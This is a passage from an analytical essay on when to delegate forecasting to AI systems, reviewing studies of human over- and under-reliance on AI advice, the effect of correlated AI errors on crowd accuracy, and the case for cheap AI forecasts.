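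Supervisors also have to delegate by the categories they can see. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) shows that the best AI to delegate to can therefore be very different from the AI that performs best alone. If people will always forecast elections themselves and delegate questions about interest rates, a developer should accept worse election forecasts to get better interest rate forecasts.

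A company could sensibly let a fitted rule set the default and a person set the costs. The person could overrule the default when they know something the rule leaves out, provided they write down the reason and the company scores these decisions too. If the overrides lose money over time, the company should allow fewer of them.

### How people use AI advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) gives the usual definitions, in which people over-rely on AI when they accept wrong advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. These don't quite work for probabilities, because a single outcome doesn't show whether a 55% forecast was right. For forecasts, over-reliance means giving the AI more weight than its record justifies.

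In an online city-management game with 69 participants, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found that people who received two AI recommendations kept about a third of the weight on their own first estimate. Whether this is too much depends on how accurate that estimate is. If a person's errors are independent of the AI's, this weighting beats using the AI alone as long as their typical error is less than about 2.2 times the AI's. Someone whose typical error is three times the AI's would do better using the AI's forecast alone.

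*AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that AI assistants improved human forecasting. More recent studies are less encouraging.

| Experiment | Measure | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming, Polymarket questions | Brier score × 100 (lower is better) | 14.7 | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, questions on which the AI was unsure | Share right | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |
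| Marcoccia and colleagues, film questions chosen to defeat the AI | Share right | 28% | Almost none | 10% |

The first row comes from *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), a pilot study with 77 people in its main analysis. Ming sorted the people who had AI into three groups by how they used it. The 24 who mostly copied its answers scored 10.4. The nine who used it to check a guess they had already made scored 31.7, worse than the 25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The nine who went back and forth with the AI scored 3.8, close to the market's 3.5.

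Ming emphasizes this last group, who were also more curious, more humble about their knowledge and better at seeing other people's perspectives. But nine people are too few to support a strong conclusion, and Ming grouped them after the fact instead of assigning them a way of working. Some may also have known the market's price, since Ming's notes mention participants asking what the market might be missing. The average score for everyone with AI, 13.6, doesn't depend on this grouping. It was only slightly better than the score of people without AI and much worse than the AI's own, so people with AI in this study missed most of the gain they could have had by using its forecasts unchanged.

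Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers with short explanations, which raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points, to about the level of the AI alone. Nearly all of the clear improvement came from questions the AI had answered correctly. Where it was wrong, people improved by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. People therefore adopted the AI's good answers without reliably catching its bad ones, though catching errors is the usual reason for having a supervisor. More explanation may not help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to another AI's predictions about income and reoffending had no significant effect on accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

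AI advice can also stop people from abstaining. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using questions about small visual details in films that the AI nearly always got wrong. In the first, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In the second, AI access also raised average confidence from 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

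Paying people for accuracy helped only a little. A correct answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten cents and declining cost nothing, so people should have answered only if they were more than 50% sure. With AI available, they declined 2% of the time and answered correctly 17% of the time. In a later study that reminded people of the payments before every question, they declined 8% of the time with AI and 41% without it. The questions were meant to defeat the AI, so these figures are weak evidence of the harm from ordinary use. But they suggest that a supervisor who is supposed to notice when nobody knows the answer may stop noticing once an AI supplies one.

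Skilled people also make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. In another part of the trivia tournaments, teams answered first and then saw two AI suggestions. Gor and colleagues found under-reliance in 3.9% of opportunities and over-reliance in 1.7%. When one of the AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. A second opinion that shares people's mistake can therefore make them harder to correct.

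### Cheap forecasts where no market exists

The strongest argument for wider delegation is that AI forecasts are cheap. FutureSearch's forecast about respiratory infections took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters would charge thousands of dollars and need weeks. A forecast with a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving someone $1,000 is worth $10, so paying $8 makes sense even if the forecast rarely changes the decision, as long as it doesn't mislead them just as often. Most charities, small companies and local governments will never have a prediction market on their own questions, so their realistic alternative to an AI forecast is often no forecast.

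Critics reply that a low price doesn't help if nobody can tell whether the forecasts are any good. When Astral Codex Ten asked about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, a cause its author supports, FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The author didn't accept these numbers, reasoning that the systems were probably not good at forecasting such an unusual event. That may be right, but anyone can use the same argument against any unwelcome forecast. One safeguard is to decide, before seeing the AI's answer, which kinds of question to trust it on. Even if the chance is only 1%, a donor still needs to know how much their money would raise it, because a small increase could be worth paying for if the treaty were valuable enough.

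Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, raises two further objections. The first is that predictions can be attempts to shape the future, and powerful companies control the systems that make them. A trusted forecast that a bank will fail could cause a run that makes it fail, and the forecast would then be scored as correct. The second is that making a forecast has value apart from the number. Planning exercises bring experts and decision makers together, and people who take part in forecasting tournaments tend to become less politically polarized. Someone who buys a probability for $8 gets neither benefit. The second objection is weaker for the many questions that nobody would otherwise have examined, because a purchased forecast replaces no discussion.

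Developers have an incentive to overstate what their systems can do, and the link between belief and delegation suggests that doing so leads people to delegate more. Critics such as Good Judgment, which says it always keeps people involved in its client work, can have interests too. A buyer can avoid both problems by recording the system's forecasts on the buyer's own questions, along with what it would have decided without them.

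Agreement between AI systems is a poor substitute for such a record. The systems often use similar models and the same websites, so they can share errors. Suppose ten systems are each typically off by ten percentage points. Their average would typically be off by about three points if their errors were independent, but by about nine if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

### When the reference forecaster uses AI

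When many people use the same AI system, their average forecast can become less accurate even as their individual forecasts improve. If 100 people are each typically off by 20 points, with independent errors, their average is typically off by about two. If half of them copy an AI that is typically off by ten, each of those fifty becomes more accurate, but the crowd's average is now off by about five points, because the fifty share the AI's error and averaging doesn't cancel it.

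Human forecasts can be worth keeping even when they are less accurate than an AI's. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of people and language models did better than groups of either alone. The models were individually more accurate, but the people were more varied. The paper also cites an earlier finding that language models' forecasts became 17% to 28% more accurate when they saw the median human forecast. That median would be less useful if the people had taken their forecasts from the same models.

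Experts may also adjust their stated forecasts to offset an AI's influence. Liu and Sinchaisri analyze an adviser who expects clients to consult an AI and wants to steer their final estimates. Suppose an economist believes the chance of a rate cut is 70% and expects the client to average the economist's stated forecast with an AI's 55%. The economist has to say 85% to bring the client to 70%. In Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, adjusting advice this way made people's final forecasts more accurate on average. But a client who doesn't consult the AI ends up at 85%, and anyone who compares the AI with the economist's public statements will underestimate the economist and overestimate the AI.

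Astral Codex Ten predicts that prediction markets will benefit instead. Because AI can research a question with little effort, hundreds of agents could trade even on obscure ones, and the price would give people with different AI systems a common reference. Many prices are unreliable today because there is too little trading, and the added trades could fix this if the agents have different information or make different errors.

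The rule of delegating only where the AI demonstrably outperforms the reference will stop making sense if it works. A reference price set mostly by good AI forecasters will be hard for any single AI to beat. An AI that only matched the price would fail the test, even if it were much better than the people who once set it. To find out whether AI still adds anything to human judgment, somebody will have to keep paying people to forecast at least a random sample of questions, as in FutureEval, but with a rule against using AI.
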